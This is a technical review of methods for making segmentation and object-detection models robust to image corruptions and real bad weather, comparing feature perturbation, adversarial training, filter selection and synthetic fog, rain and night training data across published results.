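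CWFA makes this change with probability 0.3 during training and never at test time. Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 9 for the three smaller SegFormers and 15 for the three larger ones, which is strong enough to make an ordinary model's predictions much worse. They tested all six on the segmentation version of Cityscapes-C and on a second set of nine corruptions, which Eric Mintun and colleagues designed to be unlike the standard ones. Each cell gives the mIoU without CWFA, then with it.

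| Model | Clean | Cityscapes-C (mPC) | Second set (mPC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B0 | 76.3 → 76.4 | 49.2 → 57.4 | 43.1 → 49.5 |
| SegFormer-B1 | 78.5 → 78.2 | 52.8 → 61.7 | 46.9 → 53.4 |
| SegFormer-B2 | 81.0 → 81.2 | 58.3 → 66.7 | 52.8 → 60.1 |
| SegFormer-B3 | 80.9 → 81.5 | 60.7 → 68.2 | 56.1 → 61.8 |
| SegFormer-B4 | 82.6 → 82.1 | 65.4 → 69.0 | 57.6 → 63.9 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 82.4 → 82.2 | 66.7 → 69.3 | 58.8 → 63.9 |

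With CWFA, clean scores change by about half a point at most, and training takes only 2% longer. Small models gain the most. B0 comes within a point of an ordinary B2 on corrupted images, although B2's backbone has seven times as many parameters. B5 gains less and scores about the same as FAN with both of Guo and colleagues' changes to attention (69.7).

Most of the improvement comes under noise and snow. B1's score rises from 23.7 to 51.4 under impulse noise and from 28.3 to 49.3 under snow. The main failure is under JPEG compression, where CWFA raises the scores of the four smaller models but lowers B4's from 58.5 to 53.9 and B5's from 58.9 to 54.7.

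The benefit extends beyond the standard corruptions to the second set, but more than three-quarters of B5's average gain there comes from two kinds of noise. The score rises from 31.4 to 56.9 under single-frequency noise, a regular pattern of waves, and from 58.5 to 69.0 under blue noise, which is mostly fine-grained. On four of the other seven corruptions, it changes by less than a point.

CWFA lowers scores on clean images more on ADE20K. B1 loses 1.6 points on clean images and gains 2.5 on corrupted ones, while B5 loses 1.1 and gains 2.1. Results also vary between transformers. On Cityscapes-C, CWFA adds 5.9 points to Twins-PCPVT with no loss on clean images, 3.7 to Twins-SVT with a two-point loss, and only 1.2 to Swin-T. Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues suggest that CWFA works best with global attention, which Swin lacks.

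### Where, when and how to perturb

Most of the gain in mPC comes from perturbing the early stages. In a shorter experiment with B0, perturbing only the first stage raised mPC from 50.5 to 53.6, and perturbing the first two raised it to 55.9. Perturbing all four added only 0.3 more.

The starting point of CWFA also matters. When it began at the first training step, B1 scored 64.4 on clean images and 45.4 on corrupted ones. Starting it after 16,000 of the 160,000 steps raised these scores to 78.2 and 61.7. Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues argue that the network must learn useful features before it can benefit from having them perturbed.

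The method also works on a model that is already trained. Fine-tuning a trained B5 with CWFA for 16,000 steps gave an mPC of 69.7, slightly higher than the full training run. Its JPEG score was 59.0, compared with 57.2 after the same fine-tuning without CWFA. The JPEG loss in large models isn't inevitable, and fine-tuning is worth trying first for anyone who already has a trained B5.

Two further ablations are meant to show why the formula works, but neither is a clean test. In one, Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues removed the averaging and added a rescaled copy of the whole feature grid, which left B0 and B1 no more robust than before. They conclude that computing the perturbation channel by channel is essential. But their formula gives this variant's perturbation a total length of $\epsilon$, whereas CWFA adds a vector of length $\epsilon$ at every position, for a total of $\epsilon\sqrt{HW}$.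 On a first-stage grid of 256 by 256 positions, CWFA's perturbation is 256 times as large, so the variant may have failed only because its perturbation was too small.

The other ablation replaced the channel averages with random Gaussian values, one per channel. This raised B1 from 52.8 to 56.7, compared with 61.7 for CWFA. The random vector's length depends on the number of channels instead of being fixed at $\epsilon$, so the two versions differ in strength as well as direction.

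### Feature perturbation or image augmentation?

Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues also trained SegFormer with AugMix, leaving out its consistency loss. AugMix lowered the clean score by less than a point at every size, a much smaller loss than the three points that Zheng and colleagues measured. On corrupted images, CWFA leads by 5.2 points for B0 but by only 0.3 for B5. The near tie for B5 hides large differences:

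| SegFormer-B5 (mIoU) | Ordinary | AugMix | CWFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 55.2 | 62.7 | 66.6 |
| Defocus blur | 69.4 | 64.7 | 69.9 |
| Snow | 43.1 | 60.2 | 58.2 |
| Frost | 48.7 | 65.7 | 53.6 |
| JPEG compression | 58.9 | 64.4 | 54.7 |
| Mean of 16 corruptions | 66.7 | 69.0 | 69.3 |

AugMix is the better choice for a camera that sends compressed video, and CWFA for one that is often out of focus. AugMix lengthens training by 47%. PixMix, a related image-mixing method, lengthens it by 49% and is about as good as CWFA on the two smallest models. Combining AugMix and CWFA is an obvious experiment because they have different weaknesses, but Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues report no results for it.

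They compared CWFA with training on one corruption at a time, which helps show how far the benefit of training on one corruption extends to others. They fine-tuned a B0 on each corruption and averaged its scores over the others, excluding all noises if the training corruption was a noise and all blurs if it was a blur. The fair baseline is the ordinary model's average over the same corruptions, which can be calculated from its individual scores.

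| Training corruption | Ordinary B0 on the rest | After training on it | CWFA on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 46.5 | 47.7 | 54.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 54.4 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| Snow | 51.0 | 57.3 | 57.1 |

Training on motion blur barely helps with anything except blur, but training on snow raises the score under Gaussian noise from 25.3 to 41.9. Rodriguez Salgado and colleagues conclude that CWFA is more effective than adding any single corruption, but under Gaussian noise a B0 trained with CWFA scores 41.7, about the same as with snow. If the builder knows which corruption to expect, training on it directly works far better. A B0 trained on Gaussian noise scores 66.2 under that noise.

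### Changing the mean and the contrast of each channel

A closely related method predates CWFA. Fan, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *Normalization Perturbation*, start from AdaIN, the style-transfer method behind most stylized training. Normalization perturbation (NP) needs no painting. It multiplies the mean and standard deviation of each feature channel by random factors. If $\mu$ is the mean of a channel, each feature value $x$ in it becomes

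$$y=\alpha\,(x-\mu)+\beta\,\mu$$

The factor $\alpha$ scales the differences between positions, and $\beta$ changes the mean. NP draws both from a Gaussian distribution centred on 1, separately for every channel and image. During training, it acts with probability 0.5 after the first two stages of a ResNet.

CWFA is a special case of this formula, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1+\epsilon/\|\mu\|$ for all channels, where $\|\mu\|$ is the length of the vector of means. Both methods therefore shift a channel in proportion to its own mean. The unsuccessful Gaussian variant of CWFA ignored the mean, which may be another reason it did worse.

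Fan and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 on Cityscapes and tested it on Foggy Cityscapes and on BDD100K. All scores are AP50.

| Training | Cityscapes | Foggy Cityscapes | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, first two stages frozen | 58.1 | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| Ordinary, nothing frozen | 59.5 | 16.3 | 20.5 |
| Random styles applied to images | 51.9 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
| Colour changes, blur and similar augmentation | 57.2 | 35.5 | 30.5 |
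| Random styles applied to features | 58.2 | 42.0 | 29.0 |
| NP | 58.7 | 44.0 | 30.1 |
| NP with the augmentation | 57.6 | 45.2 | 32.6 |

NP doubles the score in fog without lowering the clean score. Restyling the images helps much less and lowers the clean score by six points. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to two things. Generating images can damage their content, and NP's random factors produce a greater variety of styles.

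On BDD100K, however, ordinary augmentation does as well as NP, so NP's clear advantage is limited to simulated fog. Fog suits NP unusually well because it mostly lowers contrast and shifts colours towards a common grey, and NP varies the same two properties in feature space. These tests don't measure robustness to noise or compression.

In the second row of the table, fine-tuning the first two stages on clear street scenes raised the Cityscapes score by 1.4 points but lowered the score in fog by almost six. Object detectors are commonly trained with those stages frozen, and this result is a good reason to keep doing so.

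Like CWFA, NP works better when applied to early stages. It scored about 41 in fog when applied only after the first or second stage, but 27.7 when applied only after the third. Using separate random factors for each position instead of each channel gave a score of only 24.9. The results for a ResNet detector and a SegFormer therefore both favor perturbing the early stages and treating all positions in a channel alike.

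### Adversarial examples with separate statistics

An adversarial perturbation is computed from the model itself, so it changes as the model learns. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021) uses adversarial examples during fine-tuning because robust pretraining did little for EfficientDet, a family of one-stage detectors. A detector whose backbone had a much lower ImageNet-C error was no better on corrupted COCO images than one with an ordinary backbone. Yamada and Otani's later results agree with this finding.

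Their method, Det-AdvProp, adapts AdvProp, a technique for classifiers. AdvProp relies on batch normalization, a step that rescales each channel using its mean and standard deviation. During training, these statistics come from the current batch, and the network stores running averages of them for test time. Clean and adversarial images have different statistics, so an average over both fits neither. AdvProp therefore keeps a separate set of statistics for each kind of image but trains all the other weights on both. The finished detector keeps only the clean set, so it is no larger or slower.

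A detector has two losses to attack, one for the classes and one for the positions of the boxes. Det-AdvProp computes an adversarial image for each, with a single step along the sign of the gradient, and keeps whichever raises the total detection loss more:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{cls}}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{cls}}),\qquad \hat{x}_{\text{loc}}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{loc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=\arg\max_{x'\in\{\hat{x}_{\text{cls}},\,\hat{x}_{\text{loc}}\}}L_{\text{det}}(x')$$

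The training step then minimises $L_{\text{det}}(x)+L_{\text{det}}(\hat{x})$. Attacking the combined loss directly is less effective because the two gradients can partly cancel.

The table gives the clean AP on COCO, followed by the mPC on COCO-C.

| Detector | Ordinary | Det-AdvProp |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 34.3 / 21.4 | 34.0 / 22.1 |
| EfficientDet-D1 | 40.2 / 24.4 | 40.1 / 26.1 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 / 26.7 | 43.4 / 28.0 |
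| EfficientDet-D3 | 46.8 / 28.8 | 47.6 / 30.8 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 / 30.1 | 49.8 / 32.8 |
| EfficientDet-D5 | 51.3 / 31.4 | 51.8 / 33.7 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 35.6 / 17.8 | 36.1 / 19.7 |

Larger detectors improve on both clean and corrupted images. The three smallest lose up to 0.3 points on clean images. With a gentler attack, which steers the detector towards randomly chosen labels, they instead gain 0.3 to 0.4 points and keep some of the robustness. Adding AutoAugment raises D4's mPC further, to 33.9.

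The largest gains come under noise, which is surprising because the training perturbations are small, with $\epsilon$ equal to one brightness level out of 255. Gaussian noise at severity 3, which Becker and colleagues measured at 15.8 decibels, changes pixels by about 41 levels (root mean square). The detector evidently learns something more general than resistance to the exact perturbations used in training.

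Det-AdvProp's main drawback is that it takes about three times as long to train. To match that training time, Chen and colleagues trained ordinary detectors for 900 epochs instead of 300. D3's clean score rose by 0.2 points and its corrupted score did not change, so longer training doesn't explain Det-AdvProp's improvement. Few of the augmentation studies include this control.

Choosing between the two attacks adds little, although Chen and colleagues call the choice crucial. Attacking only the classification loss gives an mPC of 32.6 for D4 and 33.6 for D5, within 0.2 points of the full method, and requires one attack computation instead of two. Attacking only the box loss is clearly worse for D4, at 31.7. Chen and colleagues take this to suggest that corruption mainly harms the classification part of a detector.

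### What ordinary adversarial training costs

Without these changes, adversarial training does lower clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested an earlier adversarial training method for detectors, by Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang, with the same $\epsilon$ of one brightness level:

| Training (clean AP / mPC) | EfficientDet-D1 | EfficientDet-D3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 / 24.4 | 46.8 / 28.8 |
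| Adversarial training | 38.0 / 24.7 | 45.3 / 29.9 |
| Det-AdvProp | 40.5 / 25.6 | 47.6 / 30.8 |

Adversarial training lowers D1's performance by 2.2 points on clean images and raises it by 0.3 on corrupted ones. For D3, the loss is 1.5 points and the gain is 1.1. It therefore gives some protection against ordinary corruptions, but both models lose more on clean images than they gain on corrupted ones. Defences against deliberate attacks usually train with a much larger $\epsilon$, often eight levels, and Zhang and Wang reported a 12% drop in clean AP.

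For segmentation, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* collects published scores for PSPNet. The undefended model scores 76.9 mIoU on clean images and 0.1 under a strong attack. With standard adversarial training, it scores 74.8 on clean images and 17.1 under attack. With a refined version called DDC-AT, it scores 76.0 and 23.0. The loss on clean images is moderate, but these scores don't include corrupted images, so they give no reason to adopt adversarial training against noise or fog. The rest of the benchmark doesn't either, because resistance to attacks and resistance to corruptions were at best weakly related across its segmentation models.

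Adversarial training was still the dominant defence for detectors in July 2026, according to Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*. They point out that it usually depends on a particular attack, perturbation size and loss, which may limit its value against other attacks. Their alternative is to limit how sensitive the network can be. A function $g$ is $L$-Lipschitz if a change $\delta$ in its input can never change its output by more than $L$ times as much:

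$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The bound for a whole network is the product of the bounds for its layers, so LipSSD builds an older one-stage detector, SSD, mostly from layers that cannot enlarge a change in their input. Combined with adversarial training on PASCAL VOC, this raised AP50 under unfamiliar attacks by up to 15 points over an adversarially trained SSD. However, the constraint rules out pretrained weights, and LipSSD was tested only against attacks. The bound also loosens as $\delta$ grows, and ordinary sensor noise is many times larger than a typical attack. The only earlier Lipschitz-constrained detector that Lébé and colleagues know of was tested on Gaussian noise and blur, but on a custom set of maritime images with two classes.

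### Keeping the stable filters

*Suppress and Diversify* (S&D), a 2026 method by Yang and colleagues, changes the network's filters instead of its features or input. During a few early epochs, it compares how the first-layer filters respond to clean images and to corrupted copies, and stores the most suitable set. It then keeps the half of those filters whose output changes least and replaces the other half with altered copies, with channels shuffled and weights flipped or transposed, before normal training continues. The comparison takes a third of a second in a 38-minute epoch.

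S&D uses corrupted images only to rank filters, and Yang and colleagues report gains regardless of which corruptions they use to do so. Each pair of scores below gives the result on clean images, then on corrupted ones.

| Model | Dataset and score | Ordinary | S&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | COCO, AP | 37.6 / 17.5 | 37.2 / 18.2 |
| YOLOv5s | COCO, AP | 39.8 / 19.9 | 39.1 / 22.1 |
| YOLOv8s | COCO, AP | 46.1 / 25.5 | 45.0 / 27.0 |
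| DeepLabv3+ | Cityscapes (segmentation), mIoU | 78.6 / 36.2 | 77.9 / 39.2 |
| Mask2Former | Cityscapes (segmentation), mIoU | 79.3 / 40.8 | 77.3 / 47.1 |
| Mask2Former | ADE20K, mIoU | 47.2 / 25.2 | 46.4 / 29.2 |

Yang and colleagues acknowledge a consistent trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on corrupted ones, and suggest that filters which stay stable under corruption may suppress details that help on clean images. Det-AdvProp avoids this trade-off in large detectors but triples the training time, whereas S&D adds almost no training time.

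The gains mostly disappear in real bad weather. On ACDC, four of six segmentation models changed by 0.3 points or less, PSPNet gained 1.6 and GCNet gained 3.8. Mask2Former, which improved most on synthetic corruptions, fell from 47.1 to 46.9. For a Mask2Former used outdoors, S&D would therefore lower the score by two points in clear conditions and bring no measurable benefit in bad weather.

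## Training on synthetic fog, rain, snow and night

Several methods that improved scores on algorithmic corruptions did little in real bad weather. The obvious alternative is to train on scenes of fog or night if the camera will face them, but labelled photographs of these conditions are scarce. In *Time to Shine*, Rothmeier, Huber and Knoll (2024) put the share of foggy images in BDD100K at 0.2% and found no bad weather in Cityscapes. Researchers therefore turn labelled clear-weather images into bad-weather ones. Training on these images usually helps somewhat in real bad weather, but much less than training on real photographs of it.

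### Rendering, translation and generation

Rendering calculates what the weather would do to each pixel. For fog, the standard equation is

$$I(x)=J(x)\,t(x)+A\,\big(1-t(x)\big),\qquad t(x)=e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here $J$ is the clear image, $A$ is the light that the fog scatters towards the camera, and $d(x)$ is the distance to the scene point at pixel $x$. The density $\beta$ determines the visibility, which is the distance at which $t$ falls to 0.05, or about $3/\beta$. With a visibility of 150 metres, $\beta$ is 0.02 per metre, and a car 50 metres away keeps 37% of its contrast.

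Rendering weather or darkness onto an image doesn't move the objects in it, so boxes and masks stay aligned, but fog can hide an object completely while its label remains. If visibility is 50 metres, an object 100 metres away keeps 0.25% of its contrast. That is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image, so the detector is trained to predict a box where the image shows only fog. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, rendered some of their training images with fog this thick and kept all the original boxes.

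Image-to-image translation learns the effect of weather from photographs. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to alter images until a second network can't distinguish them from real bad-weather scenes. CycleGAN, a popular version, doesn't need photographs of the same place in both clear and bad weather. It also learns the reverse translation and penalises differences between the original image and the one translated there and back. This encourages the generator to keep the layout but doesn't guarantee it. Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions*, warn that GANs can alter the content drastically. They rechecked the labels by hand and kept about 1,000 of 1,500 images for each type of weather and each method.

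Diffusion models can generate a whole scene from a text description, but the scene comes without labels, so Rothmeier and colleagues drew boxes by hand on 1,538 images from the commercial generator Midjourney. When distant cars were deformed, the team labelled those that a person could still recognise. Small cars, on which detectors perform worst, made up only about 10% of the cars in these images, compared with 28% in the real test sets.

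Other generators start from the labels. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a video world model, a generator trained on a large amount of driving footage. Ren and colleagues draw the labelled lanes, signs and vehicles as a schematic video, which the model turns into a realistic scene in the weather described by a text prompt. The labels are valid if the model puts a car in every box and adds none elsewhere. Ren and colleagues then used a vision-language model to check the clips for vanished or distorted objects, and discarded 3% of the clips as a result.

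Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RealWeather*, build a similar check into the training of their video translator. A segmentation model finds the lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in the input and output videos, and the translator earns a reward for overlap between the two:

$$R_{\text{scene}}=\sum_{k} w_k\,\mathrm{IoU}\big(M_k(x),\,M_k(\hat{x})\big)$$

Here $M_k$ is the mask for element $k$, $x$ is the input video, $\hat{x}$ is the output and $w_k$ is a weight. Ning and colleagues calculate this reward on outputs that keep the original weather, because snow or fog would also hide objects from the segmentation model. The reward therefore isn't a direct check on the bad-weather videos that a detector would train on.

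*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025) restyles street scenes from the driving simulator CARLA with a diffusion model, then averages each restyled image with the original. The weights differ by class because the diffusion model often gets objects wrong. Buildings and trees take 90% of their appearance from the restyled image, but cars and traffic lights take only 10%.

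### Early results in real fog and rain

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) introduced the Foggy Cityscapes dataset in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*. They fine-tuned a convolutional segmentation model, already trained on clear Cityscapes images, only on foggy versions of 498 scenes, with a visibility of about 300 metres. Its mIoU on 101 real foggy photographs rose from 34.9 to 37.8. They chose the 498 scenes mostly for their overcast skies, since fog rendered over sharp sunlit shadows looks wrong.

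Their detection results were less consistent. Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, improved from 30.5 to 35.3 AP on cars but stayed at 10.3 on people. Only 33 of the photographs had labels precise enough for this test. In *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) used 25,000 computer-generated foggy scenes for training instead of photographs. Models trained on these scenes outperformed earlier approaches on real fog in and around Zurich, and adding the older synthetic fog improved results further.

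Rain is harder to render because each nearby drop leaves its own streak. Halder, Lalonde and de Charette (2019), in *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, simulated the streaks from the physics of falling drops but left out splashes and wet roads. Training from scratch on rain didn't converge, so they fine-tuned two models on 1,000 images at each of four intensities, from light to heavy rain. They tested the models on real images from nuScenes, a driving dataset that neither model had trained on.

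| Model | Clear, before | Clear, after | Rain, before | Rain, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (AP) | 19.5 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 11.6 |
| PSPNet (segmentation score) | 40.8 | 39.0 | 18.7 | 25.6 |

Halder and colleagues measured PSPNet's gain of 6.9 points on only 25 rainy images, which they labelled themselves. The same fine-tuning gained only two points in the heaviest rendered rain used for training. It would be surprising if the method helped more in real rain than in its own simulated rain, so the small test set probably explains the difference. The detection result is more reliable because it covers 1,000 rainy images, but the gain is only 1.5 points.

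### A strong segmentation model on ACDC

These early models performed poorly in bad weather, so they had a lot of room to improve. Shapiro and colleagues started with a much better model, Rein, which keeps a large pretrained backbone frozen. They fine-tuned it on the clear-weather photographs that accompany ACDC, then compared several additions to this training set.

The simplest addition was the same photographs with crude image effects applied. The fog effect reduces colour saturation and scatters 2,000 semi-transparent blobs over the picture, regardless of depth. The night effect shifts colours away from blue and darkens the image with a power function of exponent 2.3, which reduces a pixel at half brightness to about 20%.

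The full synthetic set combined these images with the blended simulator scenes and with real clear photographs that DAUNIT had translated into bad-weather versions. DAUNIT is a GAN trained on pairs of simulated images showing the same scene in clear and bad weather. All scores are mIoU on ACDC's validation images, averaged over ten training runs.

| Added to the clear images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Mean of the four | Clear |
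|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.5 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 74.2 | 78.6 |
| Crude image effects | 83.3 | 79.5 | 60.6 | 77.8 | 75.3 | 78.2 |
| Full synthetic set | 83.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 81.7 |
| Real bad-weather images | 85.5 | 82.4 | 62.1 | 82.5 | 78.1 | 78.8 |

Synthetic weather still helps this strong model, but by only about one point on average. Most of that gain is at night, and performance in fog doesn't improve. Adding the simulator, the GAN and the diffusion model together to the crude effects gives no further improvement in bad weather.

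Shapiro and colleagues report that their method closes 42% of the gap to training on real bad-weather images. That figure includes clear-weather scenes, where training on the full set added 3.1 points. On the four bad conditions alone, the method closes about a quarter of the gap. The clear-weather gain may have little to do with weather, since the simulator also supplied new labelled street scenes with more pedestrians and cyclists than usual.

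On ACDC's separate test images, the model scored 78.6 in bad weather, one point above the published score for Rein. The published Rein model hadn't trained on any ACDC images, but this one had trained on the dataset's clear photographs, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the streets. Shapiro and colleagues also used 20 unlabelled photographs per condition to match the colours of the diffusion images, so their method still uses some data from the target conditions.

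The same pipeline did less well for detection. The detector was EVA-02, a large transformer pretrained on COCO and then fine-tuned, and each AP score is an average over five runs. On bad-weather images, fine-tuning with the crude effects gave 33.3 AP, and fine-tuning with images from a GAN trained without diffusion images gave 33.9. Adding diffusion images to the GAN's training data lowered the score to 32.8 or 32.5, depending on the diffusion model. Fine-tuning on real bad-weather images gave 39.1. The comparison doesn't include a detector fine-tuned on clear images alone, so it ranks the synthetic sets but doesn't show how much any of them helped.

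### Video world models

The best results for generated weather come from Ren and colleagues at NVIDIA. For every real driving clip, they generated seven variants with the same layout, four of which show rain, snow, fog or night. They first trained a transformer on 2,000 real clips from an internal dataset to locate lane markings in three dimensions. Lane detection differs from object detection, but both depend on precise positions. For comparison, they applied simple rain, fog and night effects from Albumentations, a widely used image library.

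The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, on a scale of 0 to 100. The test clips are real.

| Training clips | All | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 53.2 | 45.8 | 52.4 | 54.7 |
| With simple effects, 1 per 2 real clips | 54.8 | 48.3 | 54.8 | 56.3 |
| With generated clips, 1 per 2 real clips | 56.4 | 50.0 | 57.3 | 57.5 |
| With generated clips, 1 per real clip | 56.6 | 50.6 | 57.2 | 58.1 |

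Simple effects achieve about half the gain of generated video. On the smaller Waymo dataset, the two score almost the same overall (44.6 for simple effects and 45.1 for generated video, up from 42.8), but generated video does much better at night (45.5 against 41.2). This may be partly because a darkened daytime photograph has no headlights or lit windows.

Ren and colleagues also trained detectors that predict 3D boxes. They scored them with LET-AP, a form of average precision that tolerates some error in the estimated distance.

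| Real clips | Generated clips per real clip | All | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 29.9 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 28.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 33.7 | 32.3 | 30.8 | 32.1 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 45.9 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 44.8 |
| 20,000 | 0.5 | 47.7 | 45.6 | 43.5 | 46.0 |
| 20,000 | 1 | 48.9 | 46.8 | 44.2 | 47.8 |

With 20,000 real clips, the generated clips still add two to four points. Ten times as much real data adds about 16 points. The gain across all test clips is close to the gain in rain and fog, so the detector seems to benefit from more varied data in general as well as from the added weather.

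Adding too much synthetic data can reduce its benefit. On Waymo, adding one generated clip for every two real ones raised the overall score from 62.5 to 63.4, but adding one for every real clip raised it only to 62.7. In a version with six cameras, training with the one-to-one ratio gave a slightly lower score in fog than training on real clips alone. One generated clip for every two real ones is therefore the safer starting point.

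This method also depends on a great deal of real footage, because the world model was first trained on about 20,000 hours of NVIDIA's own driving video in many kinds of weather. Some of the detector's improvement probably comes from the real rain and fog in those recordings. Ren and colleagues released the world model's weights, so others can use it without collecting that footage, but the team had to fine-tune it before applying it to Waymo.

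### How much realism matters

Human judgments of realism are a poor guide to an image's value in training. Mohamed and Huang showed 22 people pairs of synthetic foggy images, one from their renderer and one from an older dataset, Multifog KITTI. Participants chose the new renderer's image as more realistic 93% of the time. The researchers then pretrained detectors on each kind of fog and fine-tuned them on real fog. The detector pretrained on the older fog scored 27.9 AP and the one pretrained on the new fog scored 27.2, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

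The two tests used slightly different images. For the detectors, Mohamed and Huang gave both methods the same depth estimates, which removed one of the visible faults in the older fog, such as a clear sky above a foggy road. The result shows that the exact colour of the fog hardly matters to a detector, but it is weaker evidence on whether errors in depth matter.

Sakaridis and colleagues tested how much the quality of the depth map and the simulated fog matters, and found a modest effect. The original model scored 34.9 mIoU on real fog. Training on fog made with a crudely repaired depth map raised the score to 36.2. A better repair raised it to 36.8, and also smoothing the fog along object edges raised it to 37.8. The crudest version therefore gave nearly half of the full improvement.

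Classification experiments also show that less realistic training images can be more useful. Siedel and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features of generated and real images and is lower when they match. On CIFAR-100, repainting 40% to 50% of the generated training images raised this distance by a factor of three to four, yet classifiers trained on that mixture were the most accurate and the most robust.

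A wrong label probably does more harm than an unrealistic texture. In one detection test by Shapiro and colleagues, training with simulator images gave 29.9 AP, and adding images from a diffusion model that redraws the scene from its label map cut this to 20.6. A second diffusion model, which they describe as more conservative, gave 29.5. The first model produced better wet roads and reflections but also distorted objects. The crude effects, which can't distort or invent a car, gave 32.5.

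The success of video world models is consistent with this. Ren and colleagues' clips are realistic, closely match the labels, and change things that an overlay can't, such as lighting and road surfaces. Their experiment doesn't show how much each of these advantages contributes. For a builder without access to such a model, crude effects are the sensible baseline, and a more elaborate pipeline should outperform them before anyone adopts it.

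### One condition or several, light or dense

Shapiro and colleagues added one synthetic condition at a time to the clear images to test whether each kind helps most in its own condition, as it should if synthetic weather works by teaching a detector what fog or rain looks like. The table shows the AP of EVA-02 on real ACDC photographs. Scores in clear weather are low because the clear photographs contain more small objects.

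| Added to the clear images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic fog | 46.5 | 32.1 | 20.3 | 37.4 | 31.5 |
| Synthetic rain | 47.2 | 31.9 | 21.8 | 38.2 | 31.8 |
| Synthetic night | 48.4 | 31.3 | 21.3 | 38.4 | 32.5 |
| Real fog | 44.6 | 31.9 | 21.8 | 39.8 | 32.3 |
| Real rain | 51.1 | 35.9 | 21.5 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| Real night | 46.2 | 32.4 | 24.5 | 37.4 | 32.0 |
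| Real snow | 51.4 | 34.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 | 31.9 |

Real rain, night and snow images each help most in their own condition, but none of the synthetic sets does. Among the synthetic sets, night images give the best result in real fog, rain images at night, and fog images in rain. The synthetic sets differ by at most two points, and some of the differences could be due to chance. Still, the pattern suggests these images mainly add variety, much as stylized images do, and that the detector learns little from them about any particular weather.

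Training on several synthetic conditions is usually better than training on one. In a 2022 study of autonomous racing, *Vision in adverse weather* used CycleGAN to add darkness or water droplets to sunny images. With real droplets on the lens, detectors trained on sunny, dark and droplet images gained 4.4 points on average, while those trained with the synthetic droplets but without the synthetic night images lost 1.2. In Shapiro and colleagues' detection test, however, a detector trained on all three synthetic conditions scored 32.6 over the whole validation set, slightly below those trained on rain alone (33.1) or night alone (33.3).

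The density of the synthetic fog also matters. Models that Sakaridis and colleagues fine-tuned on one density coped well with thinner fog but got worse in thicker fog. Even so, training on thick fog did not give the best results on real photographs. The model trained at a visibility of 150 metres scored 36.1, compared with 37.8 at 300 metres and 37.6 at 600. Most of the photographs show light or medium fog, so the models did best when their training fog was of similar density.

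Training on a mix of fog densities avoids having to guess which one to use. Mohamed and Huang trained Faster R-CNN and YOLOX-S, a small one-stage detector, on up to 270,000 Waymo images. Some versions were trained with visibility fixed at 150 metres and others with visibility ranging from 50 to 300 metres. The mixed version did about as well in synthetic fog as the fixed one, despite training on a quarter fewer images. In real fog, the mixed version of Faster R-CNN scored slightly lower than the fixed one.

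In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) report related evidence from classification. They trained a small network to recognise traffic signs in 32-by-32-pixel images, using a second network that had learned to add snow or rain. At the highest severity of rain, the ordinary classifier was 57.9% accurate and one trained with AugMix only 29.7%. Training with severe learned rain raised accuracy to 62.8%, and training with mild learned rain raised it to 70.2%. For snow, training with the severe version worked better by two or three points.

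Those scores were measured in a benchmark's artificial weather, and a sign that fills the picture is much easier to preserve than a distant pedestrian. The study therefore can't show that learned weather helps a detector in real weather. It does give another reason to try mild weather before severe weather and to tune the severity separately for each condition.

### Adding or replacing, and clear-weather accuracy

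Mohamed and Huang's experiment provides the clearest case for keeping the original images, because they replaced all of them with synthetic fog. They tested Faster R-CNN, without further training, on 1,140 real foggy photographs from another dataset, Seeing Through Fog. The detector trained on clear Waymo images scored 6.5 AP, compared with 6.3 for the one trained on fog of a single density and 5.9 for the one trained on mixed fog. All these scores are so low that the change of camera, country and labels must be a bigger obstacle than the fog. Training on synthetic fog did not help the detectors handle that change, and both detectors trained on fog also did worse than the clear-trained one on clear Waymo images.

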